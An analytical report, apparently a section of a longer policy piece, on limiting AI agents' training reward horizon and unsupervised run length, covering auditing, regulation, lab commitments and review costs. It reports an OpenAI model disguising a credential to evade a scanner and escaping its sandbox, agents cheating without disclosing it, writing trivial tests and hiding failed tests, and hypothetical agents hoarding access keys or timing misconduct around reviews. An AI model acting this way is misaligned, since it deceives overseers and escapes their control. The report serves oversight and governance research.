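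A run that reaches its limit may also have finished its task long before. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent correctly calculated an average profit, then reread the same file and repeated the calculation until the turn limit stopped it. Raising the limit would only have allowed more repetition.

| Failure | How it shows | What to add to the run limit |
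|---|---|---|
| Restart with saved notes | A new run resumes an attempt that the last one abandoned or a reviewer rejected | Review of the notes before each restart, and a limit on total time per task |
| Delegation | Work continues under an identity that has no monitoring record | The same limit and monitor for everything an agent launches |
| Scheduled runs | Many short runs with the same goal and no review between them | A limit across all runs of the job, after which a person must renew the schedule |
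| Agents that share messages | Agents with separate tasks mention each other's results, or shared storage fills with unexplained files | Separate storage, a limit for the group and a single way to stop it |
| Faded instructions | The agent obeys a restriction early in the run and breaks it later | Fresh copies of the instructions, and tests as long as real runs |
| Routine approval | Reviewers approve almost everything within seconds, including test cases that they should reject | Fewer requests, a short account of the whole run and fixed conditions for stopping |
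| Forced stop | Duplicate records, locked files or temporary access that nobody removed | Automatic clean-up, and actions that the software can undo |
| Repeated finished work | Identical tool calls with identical results up to the limit | A stop after several repeats, before anyone extends the run |

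## Who can impose each limit and check that it is kept

Only the developer can limit the reward horizon of a model's original training, and outsiders can't determine that horizon by examining the finished model. A run limit is easier to inspect, but whoever operates the agent can usually remove it by changing a setting. *Practices for governing agentic AI systems*, an OpenAI paper, points out that there are often many stages at which someone could have prevented a harm. The table lists the parties who could act at stages from the first training run to international rules.

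| Party | Limit it can set | Records it needs | Who can undo the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The reward horizon in its own training, and a default run limit in any agent software it supplies | Its reward calculations, with the time of every event that affected a reward | Anyone who trains the model further or changes the software's default |
| Later fine-tuner | The reward horizon in the added training only | The developer's training records as well as its own | The next fine-tuner |
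| Company that deploys the agent | The run limit | Logs of actions, restarts and reviews | Staff who can change the settings, or users who start another agent |
| User | A shorter run limit than the company's | A readable account of the run so far | The user |
| Cloud or model-access provider | Caps on tokens, requests or rental time | Which accounts and sessions belong to the same job | A customer who splits the job or changes provider |
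| National regulator | Either limit, if the law gives it the power | Training records from developers and run logs from operators | The legislature, or a company that moves the work abroad |
| States acting together | Common rules on either limit | Inspection reports and counts of AI chips | Any state that leaves or cheats |

### What a developer would have to document

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers of reinforcement learning systems document the planning horizon they chose and why. In the paper's example, a driverless car with too short a horizon may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign. With too long a horizon, it may crawl along to save fuel or to prepare for congestion miles ahead, which angers other drivers and can cause accidents. Neither a shorter nor a longer horizon is safer in general, so a regulator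 couldn't set one number for every use.

Gilbert and colleagues think outside regulators would need a report that fully documents the system's learned behaviour, how the developer specified the task, and which alternatives the developer considered and rejected. The developer would also state in advance what would make it revise the report. They want third parties to be able to audit these choices and challenge them in court.

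For a language-model agent, the entry on the horizon would have to cover how the developer chose the released model, as well as the episode length. Suppose a developer reports 30-minute episodes, grading soon after each one and no value estimate at the cut-off, but omits that it chose the released model from six training runs by their scores on eight-hour tasks. That choice can favour longer-term behaviour, so the report would be misleading even though everything in it was true.

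A regulator who reads such a report still has to trust the developer. To check the report, an auditor could ask for the trajectories and rewards used in a sample of updates, and the weights saved before and after each one. The auditor could then recompute those updates and look up when each event behind a reward took place. If 1% of all updates used rewards from beyond the limit, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

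The auditor has to choose the sample, and the developer must not be able to edit the records. OpenAI has recommended storing agent transcripts in write-once accounts so that nobody can alter them later, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Write-once storage wouldn't reveal training that was never recorded. To detect that, the auditor could compare the computing time the records account for with the total used in the developer's data centres.

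Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, instead suggest measuring and controlling an agent's agency directly, as a property separate from its intelligence. A reliable measure of agency would help where training records are missing or false. It wouldn't show how long the training episodes were, though a regulator may care more about how the agent behaves than about its training settings.

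### Retraining and published weights

Anyone who can fine-tune a model can undo its reward-horizon limit. In the coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, about 500 steps of ordinary training taught a model to write trivial tests. That model had no earlier MONA training, so the experiment doesn't settle how durable such training is. But in the camera experiment, further training removed a habit the agent had learned, so developers shouldn't assume that good habits are harder to remove than bad ones.

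A developer that keeps its weights private and sells fine-tuning as a service can hold its customers to a limit, because the training runs on its machines. It can cap episode length and refuse to add value estimates. But customers may supply the scores, and could base them on much later events while submitting the job as a set of one-step tasks. The developer would see only very short episodes, so it has to ask how customers arrive at their scores.

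A developer loses these controls once it publishes a model's weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then train the model on week-long episodes and run it in a loop with no time limit. The developer receives no logs and can't recall downloaded copies. Its last chance to act is before publication, when it could fine-tune a copy on longer episodes, test the result and decide whether to release the original. Reassuring test results could still prove wrong, because outsiders will have more time to fine-tune the model and may have better methods.

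When users can run a model on their own servers, a limit on how long it runs can be enforced only if someone other than the user controls the machine. A cloud company that hosts the model can stop a run after an hour, but a user who runs it on a private server can ignore any limit.

Michael Cohen discussed the publication of model weights with the Center for AI Policy in September 2024, when California was considering SB 1047. The bill would have exposed developers to penalties for certain catastrophic harms. Some academics opposed it because they rely on openly available models for research. Cohen replied that it would discourage only releases that developers themselves judged to carry a substantial risk. He compared publishing such a model to releasing pathogens into the wild so that people could study them. The governor vetoed the bill later that month.

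Cohen's comparison assumes that researchers could study a dangerous model in a contained setting instead. Outside researchers could do this only if the developer gave them access. Without it, keeping the weights private also prevents them from checking the developer's claims. OpenAI has since called for international discussions on safety standards for both open and closed models, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

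### What operators and providers can check

The company that deploys an agent controls the run limit, but it also employs the people whose work the limit interrupts. Anthropic's usage records showed that experienced users tend to stop approving individual actions. A company that wants its limit to last has to prevent the employees it interrupts from changing the setting, and record who approved each renewal.

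An auditor can test a limit on unsupervised running time by giving the agent a harmless task that takes longer than the limit allows and checking whether the software restarts it without a person's approval. The auditor can also compare the company's logs with the bills from its model provider. If the provider charged for 90 million tokens and the logs account for only 60 million, someone may be running agents outside the logged system.

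A model-access provider, which sells use of a model over the internet, is well placed to count an agent's steps because the agent's software sends it a request at each one. If the limit were 50 steps, the provider could hold the 51st request until a person confirms that the run should continue. But it can't easily tell where one run ends and another starts. If the operator's software opens a new session every hour and passes on its notes, three days of unsupervised work looks like 72 short sessions. To link them, the provider would have to compare the content of its customers' requests, which many customers would object to. It also can't tell whether a person or a script clicked "continue", or whether the person had read anything first.

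A cloud company that only rents out machines sees even less. It may see that a server has run for 72 hours without knowing whether it is running an unsupervised agent or a shop's database. The company can switch the server off when someone reports a problem, but it can't enforce a limit on the number of steps an agent takes.

### Barring long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. An abstract of the article lists mandatory reporting and production controls among the tools for doing this. The article defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to favour whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. The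 main current example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning with a long horizon.

They prefer a ban to a licence based on tests because they expect tests to miss the danger. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that an agent that recognises a test has every reason to pass it. Researchers might trick agents for years and publish hundreds of papers on the method, only for it to fail on the first agent able to see through it.

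Applying the definition to a few agents shows where a regulator would have trouble.

| Agent | Does the definition cover it? |
|---|---|
| A warehouse agent trained on week-long episodes | Yes, if a week counts as long |
| An agent trained on 30-minute episodes, which software restarts every hour to meet a quarterly target | Unclear, because the long-term goal belongs to the whole system and not to the model's training |
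| A MONA agent whose overseer judges each step by its likely value in three years | Unclear, because the overseer forms the long-term expectation and the agent may only seek approval |
| A program that plans a delivery firm's routes for the year | Yes, but it is far too limited for the ban to apply |
| A model trained only to imitate people | Probably not, and Cohen would exempt it however well it imitates them |

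The hourly restarts are the most serious gap. If the regulator looks only at the model, a company can avoid the ban by training on short episodes and writing the long-term goal into a file. If the regulator looks at the whole system, a small firm may count as having built a long-term planning agent just by giving an ordinary agent a quarterly target. The regulator would then have to rely on the capability threshold to separate dangerous systems from the rest.

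For that threshold, Cohen suggests a list of abilities that would let an agent escape human control, together with estimates of the resources and training needed to produce them. He accepts the amount of computation used in training as a crude substitute, but he didn't commit to a figure. The EU AI Act already uses such a figure. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Osogami cites a rule of thumb for estimating the number:

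operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

For Llama 3.1, Meta's open model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives about 4 × 10²⁵, well above the EU threshold.

However, a regulator can't infer the reward horizon from the amount of computation used in training. A million episodes of ten steps can take roughly as much computation as ten thousand episodes of a thousand steps. A regulator can use computation to decide which developers to inspect, but then needs their training records to check the horizon. Osogami adds that agents gain much of their reasoning ability from computation used while they run, which a threshold on training computation doesn't count.

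The ban might also cover harmless agents. *Existential risks from AI?* (2024), a blog post on the *Science* article, objects, much as Turner did, that reinforcement learning doesn't require a system to value its rewards. If that is right, many long-horizon agents would be harmless and the ban would stop useful work for little gain. Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be safe, and even "magnificent", but says nobody knows how to identify them in advance. He doesn't expect anyone to draw a tight boundary between safe and dangerous agents soon, and he doesn't think governments can wait for one.

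A regulator could apply the definition today to a developer that openly trains on week-long episodes. To apply it to less clear cases, the regulator would need a numerical threshold for "long" and a rule for software that strings short runs together.

### Filing a run limit with a regulator

Osogami would regulate what an agent does rather than its design. Developers or deployers would tell an authority which actions the agent can take on its own and the longest sequence of actions allowed before a person intervenes, and would provide evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The authority would then decide whether to approve the agent for use. An agent that controls physical machinery would get a different limit from one that mostly writes text.

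This avoids the question of what the agent is trying to achieve. It also covers the hourly restarts, provided the authority counts all the sessions as one sequence.

A limit on the number of actions is hard to enforce because the company defines both the actions and how they are counted. Osogami thinks this gives companies a reason to define actions that let agents do useful work, and that listing every permitted action will improve safety. But a company could list "run a script" as a single action, and a limit of 50 actions would then restrict very little. The authority has to define what counts as one action itself, or at least reject definitions that let a single action hide large effects.

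Osogami suggests that the agent track its own actions and shut itself down at the limit, perhaps by making shutdown part of its objective. Having separate software count the actions would be safer, since OpenAI's long-running model disguised a credential to get past a scanner and might try to get past a counter too. Osogami lists reliable stopping among the open questions. He also concedes that malicious operators could find technical ways around the limit, and he relies on legal penalties for them.

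### What the law requires now

Neither the EU AI Act nor California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets a maximum reward horizon or a maximum time between human reviews, but both can affect how companies use such limits.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively in use, including by overriding a result or stopping the system. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting. The article sets no minimum frequency for checks. A company might therefore argue that a 72-hour run complies because an employee could have stopped it at any moment, and a regulator might answer that nobody can oversee a system effectively without looking at it. General coding agents usually fall outside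 the high-risk categories, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to most of the agents discussed here.

The duty doesn't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products covered by other EU safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Once the rules apply, companies that deploy high-risk systems will also have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, which would give an inspector much of what they need to check a run limit.

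The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models are more useful for the reward horizon, because they require providers to document how they trained a model, including the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. The reward horizon fits that description, so the AI Office could ask about it without a new law. Providers that publish their weights under a free and open licence don't have to supply this documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk.

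Timing is another problem, because a company may train a model for months before anyone outside can use it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company intends to meet the California and EU rules. Its risk assessments cover released models and, in some cases, models that OpenAI uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. These assessments come after the training that fixed the reward horizon.

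Official guidance on agents comes closer to a run limit. Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to define checkpoints at which a person must approve what the agent does next.

OpenAI now says it wants to work with Congress on mandatory national safety regulation based on capabilities, and that it will support state laws until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lawmakers could use such rules to decide which models need limits on how far ahead they are rewarded in training or how long they run unsupervised, but they would have to add the limits separately.

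### What OpenAI has committed to

Companies can also set limits on themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, committed the company to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release, and says its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI had paused internal use of its long-running model earlier that summer.

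In September OpenAI promised to slow or stop the development or deployment of any system it could not sufficiently safeguard. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models after the September incident described earlier. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, reports that OpenAI says the suspension puts it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it made the decision without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

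OpenAI decides for itself when to resume training after a pause, and training can then reward actions for consequences as far away as before, so a pause does not limit the reward horizon.

In its August statement, OpenAI also introduced something like a run limit within training. It made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at or above the level of Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. An agent could therefore continue for an hour after detection, as long as the model in the speedrun case took to find a way out of its sandbox.

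OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases, and OpenAI describes meeting their standard as an aspiration.

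*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing a training run's safety case. Someone from outside the training team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case, and the team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, OpenAI follows a prepared plan to pause every run that depends on it. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

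The person writing the dissent could examine a reward horizon by looking for ways that consequences beyond it still affect the reward. But neither Wallstreetcn's account nor The Indian Express lists a maximum episode length among the requirements. The Indian Express also reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, so they place no run limit on customers' agents.

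The people with a veto all work for OpenAI, which bears the cost of any delay. In November OpenAI said that each stage from research to public release requires a safety review, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions. This makes the final decision somewhat more independent of the training team, but a regulator would still need its own access to the company to know whether anyone had used a veto.

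The first outside checks may come from the industry itself. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. It could at least set one definition of an episode and one of a step, so that auditors could compare companies' limits.

### Agreements between states

A country that limits the reward horizon on its own may lose ground to one that doesn't. Cohen (2026) writes in a talk announcement, *The loss of control of AI*, that myopia and the other solutions he covers seem unavoidably to make systems less capable, so avoiding a race to the bottom will probably require international coordination. In the 2024 interview, he suggested treaties with verified compliance, and export controls on hardware for countries unlikely to honor a treaty.

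*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed proposal of this kind, but it has a broader aim. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would restrict the scale of AI training, ban research they consider dangerous, track AI chips, and check how the chips' owners use them.

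The scale of training is easier to verify than how far ahead an agent is rewarded. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but they can't work out the discount factor from those measurements. The cap on computation wouldn't stop a developer from training an agent on week-long episodes below the permitted scale. The research ban might prevent this if the members decided that such training was dangerous, but inspectors would then need the same training records as a national regulator, and they would have to get them from a rival state's companies.

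OpenAI's own proposal from December 2026 has a similar gap. According to InfoCom, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggest shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set level. OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because they come from the company's internal code.

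Perplexity would also be a poor guide to either limit, because a developer could move from 30-minute to week-long episodes, or an operator from hourly reviews to none, without any change in perplexity. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the levels and what role governments would play.

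## What each limit costs, and when to use both

A company that adopts either limit accepts a drawback that its competitors may not. A run limit mostly takes up people's time, which an operator can estimate in advance. A reward-horizon limit may keep the agent from learning skills it would have gained with a longer reward horizon, and this loss is much harder to estimate.

### The cost of reviewing

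An agent that works for eight hours with a review every 30 minutes needs 16 reviews. At five minutes each, that comes to 80 minutes. Ten such agents need 800 minutes, or about 13 hours, which is more than one person can do in a working day. In general,

reviewing time = number of agents × (running time / time between reviews) × time per review

One person reviewing without a break could keep six agents running, because six five-minute reviews fill each half hour. With ten agents, a full round of reviews would take 50 minutes, so each agent would work for 30 minutes and then wait for 20. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, the reviews add $10 to the cost of each hour of agent work.

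Reviewing less often saves less time than the formula suggests, because each review covers more work. Suppose the reviewer spends three of the five minutes finding their place and two reading half an hour's work. If reviews took place every two hours, each would take 11 minutes. The ten agents would need 40 reviews instead of 160, but the total reviewing time would fall only from 13 hours to just over seven.

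These figures apply only if a reviewer is always available. If the company saves on wages by having reviewers work only from nine to five, an agent that reaches its limit at half past five waits until morning.

### What shorter training gives up

The main loss from short training episodes is useful groundwork, such as reorganising code to make later changes easier. An agent gets no reward for this work unless an overseer can see its value.

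Long episodes have drawbacks too. A developer that has to wait for real events can complete at most 52 rounds of week-long episodes in a year, compared with 17,520 rounds of 30-minute episodes. A simulation that runs faster than real time can shorten the wait, but running many copies at once only produces more data per round. Kim and colleagues also found that training becomes less stable as tasks get longer.

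Competitors who train on longer episodes may therefore gain only a little. But one reader of Barak and Edelman's essay thought that even if the advantage of long-range AI were only equal to that of 50% more computing power, almost everyone might still use it, unless enough people agreed that it was more dangerous.

### Whether people with short-range AI could keep up

Barak and Edelman argue that the disadvantage may be small even over years. They compare AI that pursues long-range strategies with people who use short-range AI, since people will use whatever tools they have. Suppose one firm has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and another is run entirely by AI. In the first, an adviser might propose selling a product at a loss and explain that this will increase market share. The managers can judge the reasoning and check the result. In the second, the AI follows a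 strategy too complicated to explain, so people have to trust it blindly and stick with it for years to get any benefit.

Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies would work, because the world is too unpredictable. Complex weather models are much better than simple ones over a few days, but their advantage shrinks in longer forecasts. They also cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2. The executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that processing information quickly, where AI has its main advantage, matters less in jobs with long horizons.

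The Swedish figures are weak evidence. Commenters pointed out that boards choose executives for many qualities, which lowers their average test score even if intelligence helps. One commenter cited a study of the same data in which executives with higher scores ran larger companies and earned more. Edelman agreed that this might be the weakest point in the essay.

Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, objected that some trends persist despite noise. Resources and technology, for example, have kept growing over long periods, so plans could build on that growth. The reply was that simple rules predict such trends best in the long run, because noise disrupts complex rules more.

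Human judgement may eventually stop adding anything to what AI can do alone, as seems to have happened in chess. Barak and Edelman themselves note that teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the people would no longer help. Business is less predictable than chess, so the same may not happen there.

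The argument also assumes that people can rely on their own AI. If short-range systems become better than people at tasks such as hacking, people will need some of these systems to guard against others. One critic warned that if alignment problems are widespread, the guarding systems might join the ones they are supposed to contain. A run limit has the same weakness if the human reviewer depends on another model's summary of the work.

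Nobody has tested the two firms against each other, and part of the essay is out of date. When Barak and Edelman wrote it, reinforcement learning had had little success outside games and other simple settings. They expected the training signal to fade exponentially as tasks got longer. For example, if each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, 36% of 20-step attempts avoid dead ends, compared with 0.6% of 100-step attempts. Developers now train agents over a hundred exchanges or more, so the fading signal gives less protection against long-range competitors than it once seemed to.

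### Safety research by models with short-term goals

Carlsmith asks a narrower question: whether AI systems need long-term goals to help with alignment research. He thinks that in many cases they don't. A model can write a paper, run a brief experiment, look for bugs or try to break into a test system, and people can judge the work soon afterwards. He expects the time available for this research to be worryingly short anyway.

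A person might even achieve a long-term goal using a model that has no long-term goals. In Carlsmith's example, somebody wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. A model that cares only about the reward for its next suggestion could still help them do it, provided that they can recognise a good next step and the model can't seize control of the reward.

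Carlsmith lists four reasons to remain pessimistic:

- Some of the necessary tasks may be too hard for people to judge.
- Developers may be unable to produce a model with only short-term goals, even if they try.
- Somebody could fairly easily turn a capable short-sighted model into a dangerous long-term optimizer.
- Training on long-range results directly may simply work better.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* makes the first of these more pressing. It discusses models that mainly aim to do well in training and evaluation, and so try hard only where somebody might check. Research on making AI more capable is fairly easy to check with benchmarks, but safety research and strategy are much harder to check. Short-sighted models could therefore speed up AI development while producing safety work that only looks good.

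There are already signs of the problem. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, one researcher reports that AI systems given very difficult tasks in long-running set-ups quite commonly cheated without making this clear in their output. They typically didn't flag the cheating when they did further work on the same project, either. This informal observation can't show whether longer or shorter training episodes would have made the cheating worse.

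Redwood Research suggests using better rewards for safety research, especially towards the end of training. It expects the models to adjust after a little training, because they mainly have to learn what now earns a reward. That would make Carlsmith's proposal easier to carry out, but it would still require someone who can tell good safety research from bad.

### Dividing long projects into short tasks

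Developers can avoid some of the drawbacks of short-horizon training by dividing a long project into tasks and judging each one separately. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an early case for this approach, argues that it also helps with work whose outcomes aren't available for training, such as long-range forecasts and policy decisions.

The experimental support is encouraging but narrow, since Kim and colleagues tested subgoals only on puzzles and web navigation. Software projects don't always divide into subgoals as neatly. Twenty changes can each pass review and still fail to work together, so someone also has to review the combined result.

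Long-range forecasts are especially difficult because there is no partial result to judge. Suppose a developer in August wants a forecast of a November election, but the model pursues only rewards that arrive within a month. If asked directly, it may give a polished answer meant to impress a grader today.

In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun proposes a chain of shorter questions. In August, the model predicts the forecast it will make in September, and the developer later rewards it for how close it came. The developer scores September's forecast against October's in the same way, and October's against the election result. Because the last forecast is scored against the actual result, the model's best strategy at each earlier date is to predict that result too.

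Arun presents this as a proposal and reports no experiment. The model has to believe that the developer will score it this way, and the forecasts must not influence the election. If the model expects every later forecast to be biased in one direction, the error can grow from one link to the next, although training on the chain would penalise it.

The method also needs care under a reward-horizon limit, because it resembles adding a value estimate at the end of a short episode. Each reward arrives within a month, but over repeated training, results from November can shape forecasts made in August. This is acceptable if the model only answers questions, but if it also acts between forecasts, the linked forecasts could restore the long-range incentive that the limit was meant to remove.

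### How quickly each limit can change

The entries in this table follow from how the limits work. They are not measurements.

| | To apply it | To loosen it | To restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run limit | Minutes to change the setting, plus the time to find reviewers | Minutes | Minutes, but any harm done in the meantime remains |
| Reward-horizon limit | A new training run | Further training with a longer horizon | Hours to reload weights saved before the longer training, or another training run to keep the newer skills |

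A reply to Barak and Edelman predicted that developers could quickly fine-tune a capable model to pursue long-range goals. Carlsmith shares this worry but points out that a model someone could make dangerous doesn't raise all the same concerns as a model that is already dangerous.

Retraining a model to restore the limit is less certain to work, because Farquhar and colleagues have shown this only in a small grid world. So developers should save the model's weights before training it on longer episodes.

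A developer that needs time to fix a problem can shorten the run limit faster than it can retrain the model. If it finds out on Monday morning that its agents have been hiding failed tests, by that afternoon it can cut the limit from eight hours to 30 minutes for every agent it hosts, whereas retraining might take weeks. But if it has 1,000 agents and each reviewer can handle six, it needs 167 reviewers to keep them all running. With only 20 reviewers, it can run 120 agents, so it should decide in advance which ones it would stop.

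A run limit is also easy to relax. A manager with a deadline can lengthen it in a minute, but can't change the model's reward horizon that way. The pressure to lengthen the reward horizon comes later, when the developer plans its next model and looks at what competitors have released. It makes sense to tighten the run limit first, then train and test a model with a shorter reward horizon while that limit is in place.

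Redwood Research mentions that sloppy work from early models could help by delaying progress, if AI development slows and people do the safety research themselves. This benefit would have to outweigh the harm of leaving society worse informed.

### One maintenance job under four arrangements

Suppose a company wants an agent to replace an old encryption library throughout its payment software, a job that will take 72 hours of agent time. The company can use a model trained on 30-minute episodes or one trained on week-long episodes. It can review the work every 30 minutes, or only once at the end in a two-hour review.

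Frequent reviews require 144 checks, which take a person 12 hours at five minutes each. If the agent can work only during office hours, the job takes about 11 working days. Without the reviews, the agent finishes in three days.

Combining short training episodes with short runs offers the most protection. Redwood Research argues that short-sighted models are easier to catch because they can't wait for a better opportunity to misbehave and may not care about being found out later. It also warns that their motives may become more ambitious during deployment and spread to other copies through saved memory or shared context. Frequent reviews could catch early misconduct, and reading the agent's notes could reveal a change in its motives.

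Even so, the agent could disable a failing test and benefit within the same half hour. It could also report that it had finished when half the files still used the old library, much as Shen and colleagues' agents stopped too early after training with a low step cap. The company can check for this by searching the supposedly finished files for the old library. Reviewers might also approve all 144 stretches out of habit, so the company can plant a few faults and count how many the reviewers notice.

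Running the same short-trained model for 72 hours saves ten hours of reviewing, but the company could lose three days' work. A mistake on the first evening can spoil everything built on it, and an instruction to leave customer records alone may drop out of the prompt. If the agent cheats early on, it may not mention this in its later reports. The company should compare the first and last few hours of several runs, counting broken instructions and claims that the logs don't support. If the counts are higher in the last few hours, the runs are too long for this agent.

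A model trained on week-long episodes may do the job better, for example by first building a tool that speeds up the later changes. But it may keep an access key on Monday because the key will be useful on Thursday. If reviews happen every 30 minutes, each step could look harmless. To notice the pattern, reviewers would have to compare one 30-minute stretch with another, and if that doubles the time per review, total review time rises to 24 hours.

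The company can run the password test described earlier and look for files or permissions that no current task requires. It should also check whether misconduct is more common just after a review than just before one. That would suggest the agent has learned to anticipate reviews.

Combining long training episodes with long unsupervised runs requires only two hours of reviewing, but the agent can prepare something on Friday and benefit from it on Sunday before anyone has looked. The company then depends on a monitor that can stop the run automatically and on strict limits on what the agent can access. New accounts, unexplained scheduled jobs and repeated attempts to get past a block are warning signs. Restoring the software from a backup may not be enough if payments have already gone out.

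| Training episodes | Unsupervised runs | Reviewing time | Judgements that rest on evidence | Judgements that rest on argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 12 hours | Agents may stop early, and can exploit a test within one step | Short-sighted agents are easier to catch |
| Short | Long | 2 hours | Software can drop old instructions, and agents in long-running set-ups often fail to report cheating | Short-term motives may change during use |
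| Long | Short | 12 to 24 hours | Looking further ahead brought out an exploit in a grid world | A language model would prepare over several days and hide it from reviewers |
| Long | Long | 2 hours | One of OpenAI's long-running models spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox | Week-long training episodes make such behaviour more likely |

For this job, the company should start with the short-trained model and frequent reviews. If the early reviews find few problems, it can lengthen the runs for work that is easy to undo, such as changes to a separate copy of the code. Changes to the live payment system justify keeping both limits, because a mistake there can cost the company far more money than 12 hours of reviewing. If the supplier won't say how far ahead the model was rewarded in training, the company should assume the horizon was long.
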